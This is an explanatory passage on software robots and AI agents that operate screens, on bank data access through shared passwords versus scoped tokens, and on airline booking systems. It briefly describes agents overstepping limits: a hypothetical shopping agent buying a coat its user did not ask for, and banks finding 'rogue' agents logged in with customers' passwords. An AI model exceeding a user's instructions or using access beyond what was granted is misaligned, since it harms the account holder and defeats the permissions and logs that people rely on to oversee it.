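Telefónica O2, then the second-largest mobile operator in the United Kingdom, had moved much of its back office to India, starting in 2004. The work there later grew from about 400,000 transactions a month to more than a million, and Indian wages were rising. In 2010 Wayne Butterfield, who ran the back office, tried Blue Prism's software on two simple, frequent tasks: moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and applying a credit to an account. Blue Prism's consultants had the robot working within two weeks.

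O2's IT department objected that it already owned a business process management system, software that normally connects to the logic beneath the screens. A team used that system to automate SIM swaps and one similar task in three weeks. O2 therefore had an alternative to working through the screen, but it chose the robots for financial reasons. Butterfield projected that automating ten processes would pay back its cost in ten months with robots, compared with up to three years with the other system. The three-year business case showed a net benefit of nearly £1 million for the robots and none for the other system.

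According to Lacity and colleagues, the difference came from the cost of IT staff. The management system needed software developers, while back-office employees could build the robots after some training. Butterfield could reassign those employees without affecting the back-office budget. Their time still cost O2 money, so if the business case treated it as free, the comparison unfairly favoured the robots.

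By April 2015 O2 had more than 160 robots, counting each Blue Prism licence as one robot. They handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month across 15 core processes, about 35 percent of the back office's transactions. Three employees had built all the automations. Lacity and colleagues report that the investment paid for itself in 12 months and returned between 650 and 800 percent over three years.

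The researchers interviewed customers, vendors and advisers, and the O2 story relies heavily on Butterfield, who had started the project. Blue Prism sponsored the research. The study doesn't show how the return was calculated, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the others. SSON's *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%* puts the three-year net benefit at £950,000. If the return is net benefit divided by cost, the whole programme cost between £119,000 and £146,000, or less than £1,000 per robot over three years. The calculation probably covers an earlier, smaller rollout or leaves out some of the costs.

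O2's transaction volume is easier to believe because a similar deployment had a comparable rate per robot. Lacity and Willcocks (2017) describe the energy company npower, where more than 300 robots processed about a million transactions a month, or roughly 3,300 per robot, compared with about 2,800 at O2. The average return at npower was 200 percent within 12 months.

### How scripts break

The shop's script can fail in several ordinary ways. If an update renames "Postcode" to "Postal code", the selector finds nothing and every row fails. If the program opens a box that reads "This customer has an unpaid bill. Continue?", the box covers the "Save" button, and the robot has no instruction for closing it. A clerk would handle either problem quickly. These failures are at least visible, because the robot stops and marks the row.

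A slow page can do more damage. When the robot clicks "Find", the previous customer's record may stay on the screen for a few seconds while the new one loads. That record also has a field named "Postcode", so the robot stops waiting and types Ines's postcode into the previous customer's account. The program displays "Saved" and the run log shows a success. To prevent this, the developer has to add a check that the account number on the screen matches the one in the row.

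Schulz and colleagues had a similar problem with the laboratory portal. Their script sometimes opened the wrong frame (a page embedded within the page) because it chose the largest one, and sometimes read a frame that was still loading. They traced the script's wrong downloads to these errors and saw no more of them after correcting the rule. The portal also delivered reports in different ways, so the script needed four methods of obtaining a PDF and tried each one only if the previous one had failed.

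Robots can handle some changes in layout. In a well-known practice task called the RPA Challenge, the fields of a web form change places after every round. Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, built a UiPath robot that completed the task in all ten runs, after the developer spent about 15 minutes correcting selectors. But the developer knew in advance that the fields would move, while in real use developers often learn about a change only after the robot has failed.

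O2 also had problems unrelated to selectors. When iPhone pre-orders first opened, some excited customers ordered several times, and the robot sent them several phones. A person would probably have noticed the repeated orders. O2 had to add "common sense" rules to processes whose written rules had seemed complete. The robots also worked at a third to half of the employees' speed at first, partly because they ran on computers in Glasgow while the systems they operated were in London and Slough. Fixing this took about 16 weeks. Later, the machine that had coordinated 20 robots failed when O2 had four times as many.

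Besides repairing selectors, somebody has to watch for updates to every program the robot touches, retest the script, work through the failed rows and keep the servers running. According to EY's 2016 paper, most business users can automate a simple task after a day or two of training, but need two weeks of classes and two to three months of supervised work to build robots fit for production. Few owners appear to know what all this costs. Auditors found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, was not tracking the costs of its robots at all.

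### The 30 to 50 percent failure rate

Writers on RPA often repeat that 30 to 50 percent of projects fail. The figure comes from one sentence in *Get ready for robots*, where EY says it has seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY doesn't give the number of projects, the period or a definition of failure. It also says that companies often called it in after their first attempt had failed, so it probably saw a higher failure rate than is typical. EY wrote the paper to sell help with avoiding these failures.

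Others stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. UiPath's *Why Some RPA Deployments Fail. And What You Can Do About It* attributes it to a "recent report" and changes "initial projects" that fail into projects that "initially fail", which suggests that they later recovered. By 2019, EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* was presenting the same range as the finding of "an EY study".

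Even if the range were right, it would be weak evidence that automating through the screen is fragile. EY lists ten common causes of failure, and a changed layout is not among them. They include starting without a business case, automating the wrong process and forgetting to plan who will run the robots afterwards. Many of these would also make a project built on APIs fail.

Public audits are better evidence, though they mostly measured savings and controls, not how often robots broke. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported in 2022 that 14 robots were saving it 13,644 hours of work a year. Its inspector general found seven robots saving 1,015 hours, or 145 hours each, which is less than a month of one employee's time, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023).

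GSA had made a much larger claim in its financial report for 2020, that more than 70 robots were freeing over 240,000 hours a year. That is around 3,400 hours per robot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. GSA's inspector general found in 2023 that the agency had never checked the hours with the employees who used the robots. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) confirms that GSA has since corrected its methods.

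### Robot accounts, logs and reviews

RPA vendors and consultants also promised better controls. EY's *Robotics and its role in the future of work* (2017) lists a "full audit" of each robot's instructions and of every task it carried out. Early adopters told Lacity and colleagues that compliance risks were minimal because the software logs every action. In practice, the risk depends on which account the robot uses and whether anyone reads the log.

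A robot can have its own account or use an employee's. With its own account, the robot appears by name in the log of the program it operates, and the owner can limit what that account may do. With an employee's account, the log doesn't show whether the robot or the employee acted, as with the shop's log of Ines's session, but the robot can't do anything the employee isn't allowed to do. HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) recommended that attended robots use the rights and credentials of the employee who runs them. It also recommended that HUD collect and monitor the robots' own logs centrally, which would supply the information missing from the program's log.

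O2 gave its trial robot a separate login, but Butterfield hadn't told the security team about it. The robot completed so many transactions so quickly that the team, who didn't recognize the account's name, started hunting for an intruder, and Butterfield came close to losing his job.

Robots can also undermine separation of duties, the rule that no single person should control every step of a sensitive process. For example, a company may require one employee to add a supplier and another to approve payments, so that nobody can invent a supplier and pay it. A robot that does both jobs from one account removes this protection. Splitting the work between two robot accounts restores the protection only if different people control the two scripts.

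GSA had sensible rules for overseeing its software robots but did not follow them. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) examined a programme with 119 active robots. The agency's policy required automatic monitoring to detect robots reading or moving more data than they should, but GSA never built it. The policy also required the employees who ran the robots to review the logs every week, but they had no access to them. GSA didn't carry out the required annual reviews either. Its managers told the auditors that many of the rules were unrealistic, and in February 2023, during the audit, the agency removed all three requirements from the policy.

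The auditors read the security plans of 16 systems that robots used. None described the robots' access as the policy required, and seven didn't mention robots at all. GSA was also slow to withdraw people's access to retired robots. Of the 56 employees assigned to run them, 55 kept their access beyond the 14 days that the auditors took as the limit. Seven kept access for almost ten months to a retired robot that had handled personal data such as social security numbers. GSA accepted the recommendations but disputed some of the criticism. For example, it said that its controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed.

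These failures would matter more with an AI agent, because the agent chooses its steps while working and nobody can review them in advance. A company can check the agent's instructions and permissions beforehand, but it has to rely on monitoring and logs, the controls that GSA neglected, to find out what the agent did. With a script, the company can review the steps before they run. Someone who reads the shop's script can see that the robot never opens the payments screen, but could easily miss that a slow page would cause the robot to send Ines's postcode to the wrong account.

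*From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, by Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, describes an IBM pilot for recruiters in which the developers switched off the part of the agent that operates a browser "for governance reasons". The agent instead used 13 read-only APIs and kept a ledger of its steps. IBM could do this because the APIs existed, but a company with a 1990s accounts program that had no API would have had to let the agent use the screen or do without the agent.

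### Scripted robots against AI agents

Průcha and colleagues compared UiPath with Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, on three practice tasks. They built each automation once and measured the time until its first successful run.

| Task | Robot: successes and time | Agent: successes and time | Building time, robot | Building time, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying records into a changing form | 10 of 10, 140 s | 0 of 1 | 40 min | not completed |
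| Reporting when a share price falls below $70 | 10 of 10, 54 s | 9 of 10, 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Copying data from four invoices | 10 of 10, 20 s | 6 of 10, 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

The agent failed the form task because its software froze. Until then it had found the right field every time, even though the fields had moved. Its failures on the invoices were less predictable, and usually happened after it opened LibreOffice unnecessarily. With ten runs per task, the differences in reliability could be chance, but the differences in speed are clear. The building times come from one developer, who spent about an hour of the 240 minutes studying documentation and another hour correcting the format of the output.

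Two months later, UiPath published *UI-CUBE*, which tested five agents on 226 tasks but did not include scripted robots. On 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date from a calendar, the agents reached 68 to 87 percent of human performance. On 90 complex tasks, such as collecting sales figures or working in imitations of Salesforce and SAP, they reached only 15 to 32 percent. The human testers, who had never used these programs, completed 61.2 percent of the complex tasks, so the best agent, at 32 percent of human performance, completed about 19 percent of them.

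UiPath concluded that agents had fundamental weaknesses in memory and planning. It had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells scripted robots and its own agent took first place. The weaknesses were probably not fundamental, because all five agents ran on models from 2025 and the best agents have since outperformed a human tester on the construction company's bills in ApprenticeBench. Screen resolution was a more specific problem. Claude completed 89.0 percent of the simple tasks at 1024 by 768 pixels and 37.5 percent at 4K. A robot that finds controls by selector is much less affected by resolution, because it doesn't have to estimate positions from an image.

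The newest direct comparison is by Schulz and colleagues, from November 2026. A script and an agent each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart, and had to download the right reports and leave the rest. Of the 456 decisions across both rounds, the script got five wrong and the agent 16. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.030 per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost $0.187. The agent missed five reports in the first round and found them all in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same. The researchers also report that the agent downloaded a complete set of reports for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five it missed.

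This comparison favored the script because the portal's layout didn't change during the experiment, so the agent's ability to cope with a redesign wasn't tested. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a cheap model from 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The speed gap may last longer, since a script never has to wait for a model.

Companies can combine AI agents with fixed automation. Schulz and colleagues let the agent search and click, but gave it a fixed program for checking and downloading each report and told it to extract the reports only with that program. Many established RPA platforms now let a fixed workflow call an AI agent for a single step, such as drafting a reply to a customer's email, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). The steps before and after the agent's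 can still be reviewed.

The choice between a script and an agent may depend on how often the task runs. O2 automated a process only if doing so saved the work of at least three full-time employees, which left many smaller tasks to people. Because an agent takes so little time to set up, it can make some of those tasks worth automating. In the invoice test, the robot took 225 minutes longer to build than the agent. If a developer costs $50 an hour, that extra time costs about $190, which would pay for roughly 670 runs of the agent at the $0.28 per run that Průcha and colleagues report.

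Repair costs also make scripts less worthwhile for small jobs. In the laboratory test, the script saved about 16 cents per report compared with the agent. A two-hour repair after a redesign of the portal would cancel the savings on about 640 reports, nine times as many as the 71 in the doctor's collection. At O2's volume, the same repair would hardly matter. The doctor might still prefer the script, because if an agent misses five reports in one round and none in the next, somebody has to check every patient's file.

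## Bank accounts: from shared passwords to scoped access

Around 2000, companies began using customers' passwords to log in to online bank accounts without the banks' agreement. Budgeting apps needed balances and transactions from several banks to show a household all its accounts on one page. The banks displayed this information to customers online, but most had no API through which another company could fetch it. The apps therefore asked customers for their usernames and passwords, and a program logged in and copied the numbers from the pages. This use of a program to read and operate pages made for people is called screen scraping.

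A small app can't maintain connections to thousands of banks, so companies called data aggregators do it for many apps. Plaid is the largest in the United States. Payment apps use the same connections to check that an account exists and holds enough money. By 2024, at least 100 million American consumers had authorized some company to access their financial data, through scraping or an API, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025).

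### What an app can do with a bank password

Suppose Ines signs up for a budgeting app while her bank has no API. She types her online banking username and password into the app, which passes them to an aggregator. The aggregator has to store the password in recoverable form because its program will need to type it again tomorrow. Her bank only needs to check the password, so it can store a scrambled version that doesn't reveal it. Ines's password is now in a second place, where it is easier to steal in usable form.

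That night, the aggregator's program opens the bank's login page, enters her details and receives a session, as her own browser would. If the bank sends a one-time code to her phone, the program has to wait for her to pass it on, or give up. Then it opens the page for each account, picks out the balance and recent transactions, and logs out. It does the same the next night.

The app needs only those balances and transactions, but the session gives it access to everything Ines can see, including her mortgage, her savings and years of statements. It also lets the app do what she can do, such as pay a bill or change her contact details. Many banks ask for another code before they pay a new recipient, which limits the damage a thief could do. Otherwise, Ines has only the app's promise that it will just read her data. If she stops trusting the app, the only sure way to shut it out is to change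 her password, which also disconnects every other app that logs in with it.

The bank sees a correct username, a correct password and a series of ordinary page requests. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City pointed out in August 2026 that a bank may struggle to tell whether the account holder, an authorized company or a criminal is logging in. The network address is a clue, as it was for the shop, but an authorized company and a criminal testing stolen passwords may both log in thousands of times from one data centre. The bank therefore risks disconnecting apps its customers chose if it blocks such logins, and admitting thieves if it doesn't.

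### The consent screen and the token

The replacement sends the customer to the bank instead of sending her password to the app. Most implementations use OAuth, an open standard for giving one program limited access to an account held with another company. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Ines taps "Connect my bank". The app sends her browser to the bank's website, with the app's registered name and a list of the permissions it wants.
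2. She logs in on the bank's own page, so the app never sees her password.
3. The bank shows her the list. She chooses which accounts to include, and approves or refuses.
4. The bank sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code that works only once.
5. The app's server sends the bank this code together with the app's own secret, and receives a scoped token in return.
6. The app attaches the token to each later request, and the bank checks it every time.

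The code in step 4 is needed because anything that passes through a browser can leak, for example into the browsing history, and a stolen code is useless without the app's secret.

The bank's record of Ines's permission might look like this:

```
customer=ines     client=BudgetApp
accounts=current account
scope=balances:read, transactions:read
expires=90 days from today
```

The bank refuses anything else, as the shop did with MoveHelper. If Ines changes her mind, she can delete the entry at the bank, and her password and other apps will keep working. Deleting the entry does not erase the data BudgetApp has already copied.

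An aggregator usually sits between the app and the bank here too. In the flow that the Kansas City Fed describes, the customer authorizes the app, the app's request goes through the aggregator to the bank, and the data returns the same way. The Fed counts it as an advantage that customers then share their passwords with only a few aggregators. That is an improvement, but it protects passwords less than the six steps above, where only the bank gets the password. Whether anyone else gets it depends on who runs the login page. When the American bank Truist agreed in March 2026 to connect to Plaid through an API with tokens, its customers no longer had to give their usernames and passwords to third parties, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

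### Permission, records and liability

| | Shared password | Scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| What the app can read | Whatever the customer sees online | Listed accounts and data |
| What the app can do | Whatever the customer can do online, unless the bank asks for another code | Listed actions |
| Name in the bank's log | The customer's | The customer's, plus the app's or the aggregator's |
| Shutting out one app | Change the password, which shuts out all of them | Revoke that app's token |

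The token does less to settle who pays when money goes missing. In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, generally protects customers against transfers they did not authorize. The rule makes an exception when the person who made the transfer got the means of access from the customer, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. If an app that holds Ines's password pays the wrong person, that exception might apply and leave her with the loss. If a thief steals the password from the app, the exception shouldn't apply, and the bank may have to refund money lost through a company it never chose. That risk gives banks a reason to dislike scraping even before anything goes wrong.

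The bank's record of a token shows what the customer permitted, but not what she told the agent to do. If Ines allows an agent to spend up to £200 and asks it for running shoes, but it buys a £180 coat, the token permits the payment and the log records it correctly, yet she still has a complaint. Speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect such cases to test consumer protection law and end in litigation.

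### How often each kind of connection works

There is more public evidence on the reliability of bank APIs than on that of screen scraping. In the UK, the organization that maintains the Open Banking standards regularly publishes the availability and response times of the large banks' APIs. There seems to be no comparable public series for screen scraping. Aggregators know how often their logins succeed, but they sell connections, and any figure they published would use their own definition of success. The Kansas City Fed calls APIs more efficient than scrapers and better at delivering current data, but gives no failure rates for either.

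Scrapers of bank pages can fail for the same reasons as office robots. The bank may also demand a code while the customer is asleep, or lock the account because the login looks suspicious. An API avoids most of these problems because the token replaces the login.

Even a high availability figure would not show how many of an app's connections work. An API that is up 99.5 percent of the time is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. A budgeting app that updates overnight can try again later, but a shopper who wants to pay from her bank account during those hours will use a card. Availability also leaves out customers who give up on the consent screen or whose permission has expired. EU rules at first required customers to confirm their identity with the bank at least every 90 days to keep an app connected, and later extended this to 180 days. A customer who doesn't reconfirm loses the connection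 even if the API never fails, whereas a scraper with a stored password might have kept working for years.

### Europe required access and kept the screen as a fallback

Banks had little commercial reason to build an API for companies that might take their customers, so some governments required them to. In 2017 the UK's competition authority ordered the country's nine largest current-account providers to build APIs to a common standard. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which applied from January 2018, covered payment accounts at every bank in the Union. With the customer's consent, a licensed company could read account data or start a payment. The bank could not require a contract first, so it lost its usual way to set a price or refuse access.

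A mandate of this kind can't easily ensure that a bank's API is good. A bank that would rather not share data could comply with an API that was slow, incomplete or often down. The EU's technical standards, which applied from September 2019, addressed this by preserving access through the customer interface. A bank could either build a dedicated API or let licensed companies use the same online banking pages as customers. If it built a dedicated API, it also had to provide a fallback. When five requests in a row went unanswered for 30 seconds each, a company could presume that the API was down and use the customer interface until the API recovered.

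Unlike with the old scraping, the company had to identify itself to the bank even on the fallback route, normally with a digital certificate. It also had to record what data it accessed and justify its use of the fallback to the regulator on request. The company used the same pages as Ines, but not under her name alone. This weakens the idea that using the screen must hide the program, since the bank can log which program connected on either route if a rule requires it and the bank builds a way to check.

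Banks complained about paying for two means of access. The standards let a national regulator exempt a bank from the fallback once its API had met the quality requirements and companies had used it widely for at least three months. The exemption gave banks a reason to improve their APIs, and the regulator could withdraw it if quality fell. The weakness was that someone had to judge the quality of each bank's API separately.

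In 2023 the European Commission proposed a successor, the Payment Services Regulation, under which banks would generally have to offer a dedicated interface but would no longer need a permanent fallback. If the API failed and the bank offered no quick alternative, a company could ask the regulator for permission to use the customer interface. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard that lists every company with access to their accounts and lets them withdraw each permission. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the regulation in November 2025. Asking a regulator is much less useful to a company whose connection has just failed than being free to switch after two and a half minutes, so the proposal depends on APIs having become good enough that companies rarely need the customer interface.

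### The American rule that hasn't taken effect

The United States wrote a similar right into law earlier than Europe did but has still not put it into practice. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give customers their account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau finished its rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule required banks with at least $850 million in assets to provide 24 months of transactions and certain other account information to customers and to the companies they authorized. Those companies could use the data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service the customer had requested. Banks could not charge for this access. Unlike PSD2, the rule did not require banks to let other companies start payments, and it did not change existing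 liability rules.

Forcht Bank and two banking associations sued on the day the rule came out, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, sided with the banks and asked the court to set the rule aside. This was only a request, although the Kansas City Fed describes the bureau as having "vacated" the rule that month. In July the bureau instead asked the court to pause the case and said it would substantially revise the rule. In an August notice, it asked the public 36 questions, including whether banks should be able to charge. The official record, the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), shows 13,981 comments.

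Meanwhile, the deadlines slipped. The largest banks originally had to comply by April 1, 2026. A court order moved this to June 30, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, and a judge later barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it, so April 1 passed without effect. The bureau had planned to speed things up by issuing an interim rule that would apply immediately, but by January 2026 it had returned to the slower process of proposing a rule and inviting comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

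In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review without making the text public. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) explains that such reviews normally take up to 90 days, and often less. The 90 days ended in early November. Publication would only open another round of comments, so as of December 2026 American banks have no enforceable federal duty to offer an API. New York legislators introduced bills in March that would create a state duty, forbid fees and allow penalties of up to $10,000.

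Many large banks have built APIs anyway, partly because they expected the rule and partly to stop scraping. Smaller banks are less likely to have one, because building and maintaining an API costs them more per customer. The Kansas City Fed notes that most community banks buy their core software from a few suppliers and have to wait for those suppliers to offer a connection. Without an API, a budgeting app may still need the passwords of customers at such a bank, as apps did 25 years ago.

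### JPMorgan's fees and the 13 percent

In mid-2025, with the fee ban's future uncertain, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told aggregators that it would start charging for API access. It reportedly planned the highest fees for companies that handle payments. In September 2025 it announced an agreement with Plaid that included a pricing structure, though neither side published the prices. A spokesperson told American Banker that by April 2026 the bank had reached agreements covering all aggregator traffic on its APIs.

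JPMorgan argued that secure connections are expensive and that aggregators were overusing them. By the bank's own count, reported in PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), only 13 percent of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions. The bank attributed most of the rest to permission that customers had given once, when connecting an app, rather than to anything they were doing at the time. Plaid replied that authorized access is supposed to work this way. Customers consent at the start, and the app then needs regular updates to do its job, such as warning them about suspicious activity or an approaching overdraft.

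Both descriptions can be true. Suppose Ines's app updates her balance four times a day, and she opens it four times a week, triggering one extra request each time. That makes 32 requests a week, of which she started four, or 12.5 percent. An app that works as she wants would produce nearly the share that JPMorgan complained about, so the figure is poor evidence of abuse. It doesn't show that every update was useful either, since the app could probably check her mortgage only once a month without her noticing the difference. The wording also matters, because a customer who opens an app only to look at her balance has started a request but isn't making a transaction.

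The two sides also disagree about what the law gives the customer. Banks argue that Section 1033 requires them to share data with the customer, not with middlemen, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. They add that companies in other industries, such as social and workplace platforms, charge for their APIs. Fintech trade groups reply that the statute forbids such fees, and that large banks could use them to price competitors out of the market. A right to their own data does little for customers if they can only practically use it through an app that the bank can charge whatever it likes. But if banks can't charge anything, aggregators have no reason to avoid pointless requests.

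The higher fees for payment companies suggest that banks are doing more than covering their costs. Answering a balance request costs a bank about the same whether the app wants it for a budget or a payment, although payments may bring additional fraud. The Congressional Research Service points to another motive, which is that high prices for payment companies protect the fees banks earn when customers pay by card. Banks lose those fees when an app moves money directly from one bank account to another.

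The CFPB may settle on a compromise. It was considering whether to let banks charge for requests beyond a certain free number, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026), which relied on an earlier analysis by a law firm. If the free allowance per customer were generous, most budgeting apps would pay nothing, and banks would charge those that request data constantly. A small allowance would come close to abandoning the fee ban.

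### Whether a price sends apps back to the screen

An app that faces a fee can pay it, make fewer requests, drop the bank, or go back to scraping. Making fewer requests is often the cheapest. At a hypothetical price of 0.2 cents per request, Ines's 32 requests a week would cost the app about $3.30 a year. Updating her balance once a day instead of four times would cut that to about $1.15. A scraper would avoid the fee, but it would need repair whenever the bank changed its pages, and the bank could block it or take legal action. A modest price should therefore lead apps to make fewer requests before any return to scraping, though a price designed to keep payment companies out might have a different effect.

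There is little evidence on whether any company has left a bank's API for screen scraping. JPMorgan's agreements show that aggregators were willing to pay, but they cover only the traffic on its APIs. The clearest known case of continued scraping involves Trustly, an aggregator whose main business is payments from bank accounts. In autumn 2025, Wells Fargo and PNC Bank told Trustly to stop scraping and to use their API through Akoya, a data-sharing company that works for both banks. American Banker reported in April 2026 that Trustly had stopped using Wells Fargo's logos, as the bank had demanded, but was still scraping the bank's customer data. An API was available, and Trustly hasn't explained why it kept scraping. The reason could have been the price, the contract terms, something the API left out, or the cost of switching.

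Akoya wants the CFPB to ban scraping, because otherwise banks pay for an API while companies that dislike its terms go around it. It also wants banks to be able to charge for access. Akoya would profit from both changes, and together they would leave aggregators with no alternative if the price were too high. Europe's fallback kept screen access available when an API failed. Unregulated scraping can similarly limit the price of an API, since a bank that charges too much may drive aggregators back to scraping.

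AI agents have revived password sharing for a reason largely unrelated to fees. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major US banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts, usually because the customer had shared a username and password. One bank executive described struggling to tell agents apart, or to tell an authorized agent from a rogue one. Most of the sources were unnamed, and Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the report, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks had the same problem with budgeting apps, but an agent can decide on its own to move money.

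*'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that log in with customers' credentials when it detects them, but supports sharing data through open banking providers with the customer's permission. Meta's agent Muse already reads balances, transactions and investments through Plaid. The customer service company Sierra has also connected its agents to Plaid, so they can request access to an account during a conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra's AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026).

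These connections let an agent see the account but not act on it, and most American banks are moving towards the same read-only access for agents, Mills reports. A customer who wants a bill paid will therefore still be tempted to hand over her password, or to let the agent work in a browser where she has already logged in. The German bank Scalable Capital went further in August 2026 and opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants can set up savings plans and prepare trades, but the customer has to approve each trade, and they cannot make payments or withdraw money.

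## Airline booking: structured systems that did not end scraping

Travel agents could book flights through structured systems decades before airlines had websites. A global distribution system (GDS) connects agencies to hundreds of airlines, and the three largest are Sabre, Amadeus and Travelport. A travel agency's software can search and book most flights without opening a web page, unlike the budgeting apps, which scraped banks that had no API.

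Online travel agencies scraped airline websites even though structured booking systems existed. Ryanair, the largest airline in Europe by passenger numbers, sold 78.3 million flights in the year to February 2023. Its technology chief told the US District Court for the District of Delaware that online travel agencies had booked 18.4 million of them (*Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.*, 2025). Ryanair did not sign its first direct distribution agreement with such an agency until January 2024.

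### What a travel agent's command does

American Airlines and IBM built Sabre around 1960 for the airline's own reservations staff, and travel agencies began to receive terminals in the 1970s. Many agents still type short coded commands. Suppose Ines wants to fly from London to Madrid on June 12. An agent using Amadeus types a command for availability, the date and the two airports, and gets a list of flights. Simplified, and with an invented airline, it might look like this:

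```
AN12JUNLHRMAD

1  XX 456  J4 C2 Y9 B9 M3 K0  LHR MAD  0920 1245
2  XX 460  J9 C9 Y9 B7 M0 K0  LHR MAD  1435 1800
```

Each letter after the flight number is a booking class, which the airline ties to particular fares and conditions. The digit is the number of seats for sale in that class, and 9 means nine or more. The agent types `SS1M1` to take one seat in class M on the first flight, adds Ines's name and phone number, and asks for the price. Saving the booking sends it to the airline and produces the six-character reference Ines will use to check in. An online agency sends equivalent requests through the GDS's API, so its customers never see the codes.

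The GDS assembles the answer from several sources. Airlines file their fares and conditions in advance, usually through a company called ATPCO, and publish their schedules separately. The number of seats left comes from the airline's inventory. The GDS matches these and calculates the price, so the airline may know nothing about Ines until she books.

### Who pays for the booking

The airline pays the GDS a fee for each flight booked. The GDS often passes part of that fee to the agency as a reward for using its system, and the agency may charge the traveller as well. The airline is therefore paying for a system that the agency chooses. In September 2015 Lufthansa began adding €16 to tickets booked through a GDS to encourage agencies and travellers to use its own channels.

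A fee of this kind is harder for a low-fare airline to bear. Ryanair earned €10.56 billion from fares in its financial year to March 2026 and carried 208 million passengers, or about €51 each. A GDS fee of €5 per flight would take about a tenth of that fare, but only 1 percent of a €500 long-haul ticket.

### NDC and control over the offer

In 2012 the airlines' trade association, IATA, launched the New Distribution Capability (NDC), a standard format for messages between airlines and sellers. With NDC, the airline puts together the offer itself. An agency sends the airline Ines's dates and, if she agrees, her frequent-flyer number. The airline might reply with a seat alone for £62 and a seat with a suitcase and extra legroom for £95, both valid for 20 minutes. The agency buys an offer by sending back its identifier.

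Airlines wanted this control for several reasons. The older systems sort fares into at most 26 lettered classes, which limits how finely an airline can vary its prices. They were also built to sell seats, and support for bags and other extras was added later and unevenly. An airline that knows who is asking can price or package an offer for that customer. A direct NDC connection also avoids the GDS's fee, although the GDSs now carry NDC offers too.

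Agencies were less enthusiastic about the standard because airlines implemented it in different ways. Connecting to ten airlines could mean ten separate projects, and changes and refunds often worked worse than in the old systems. Offers that bundle different extras are also harder to compare. In April 2023 American Airlines removed many of its fares from the older GDS connections to push agencies towards NDC. Agencies and their corporate customers took business to other airlines, and American restored the fares in 2024. Withholding access is risky for an airline that relies on agencies. Ryanair was in a stronger position because less than a quarter of its sales came from online agencies.

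### Many searches for each sale

Airlines also worry about the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches for each booking. A person comparing flights might look at a dozen, while a program can check every combination of seven departure dates, seven return dates and three airports, which takes 147 searches. If it repeats them four times a day for a month while waiting for the price to fall, it makes 17,640 searches for one ticket. At a hypothetical 0.01 cents per search, these would cost the airline $1.76, and most such programs never buy anything.

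NDC makes this problem more expensive because the airline has to calculate an offer for each search, whereas a GDS can answer many searches from stored fares and schedules. Some contracts therefore limit the ratio or charge for excess searches, much as JPMorgan wanted to charge aggregators for constant requests. Agencies also show customers stored results from recent searches, which reduces the number of new searches but leaves some prices out of date.

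The Delaware case offers little evidence of how much scrapers' searches cost an airline. The two sides agreed to leave slowdowns and traffic spikes out of the trial, apart from one disputed incident, and the judge struck out a Ryanair witness's remark that agencies had slowed down the website.

### Why Ryanair kept online agencies out

According to Ryanair's *20F Statement 2026* (2026), its annual filing with American regulators, the airline lets the distribution systems Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport supply its fares to traditional travel agents and to closed booking platforms for corporate travel. It also licenses its fares to price comparison sites that don't resell them. Ryanair's policy denied online agencies the same supply, so they scraped the website even though a connection was possible to build.

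Ryanair earned €4.99 billion from bags, seats, priority boarding and other extras in the year to March 2026, almost a third of its revenue, or €24 per passenger. An online agency can sell its own insurance, hotels and car hire to passengers who have just chosen a flight. Ryanair warns investors in its filing that scraping could reduce its revenue from extras. If the 18.4 million flights that agencies booked in 2022–23 had each brought in €1 less in extras, the loss would have been over 80 times what Ryanair spent in a year on hosting the software that blocks agencies' bots.

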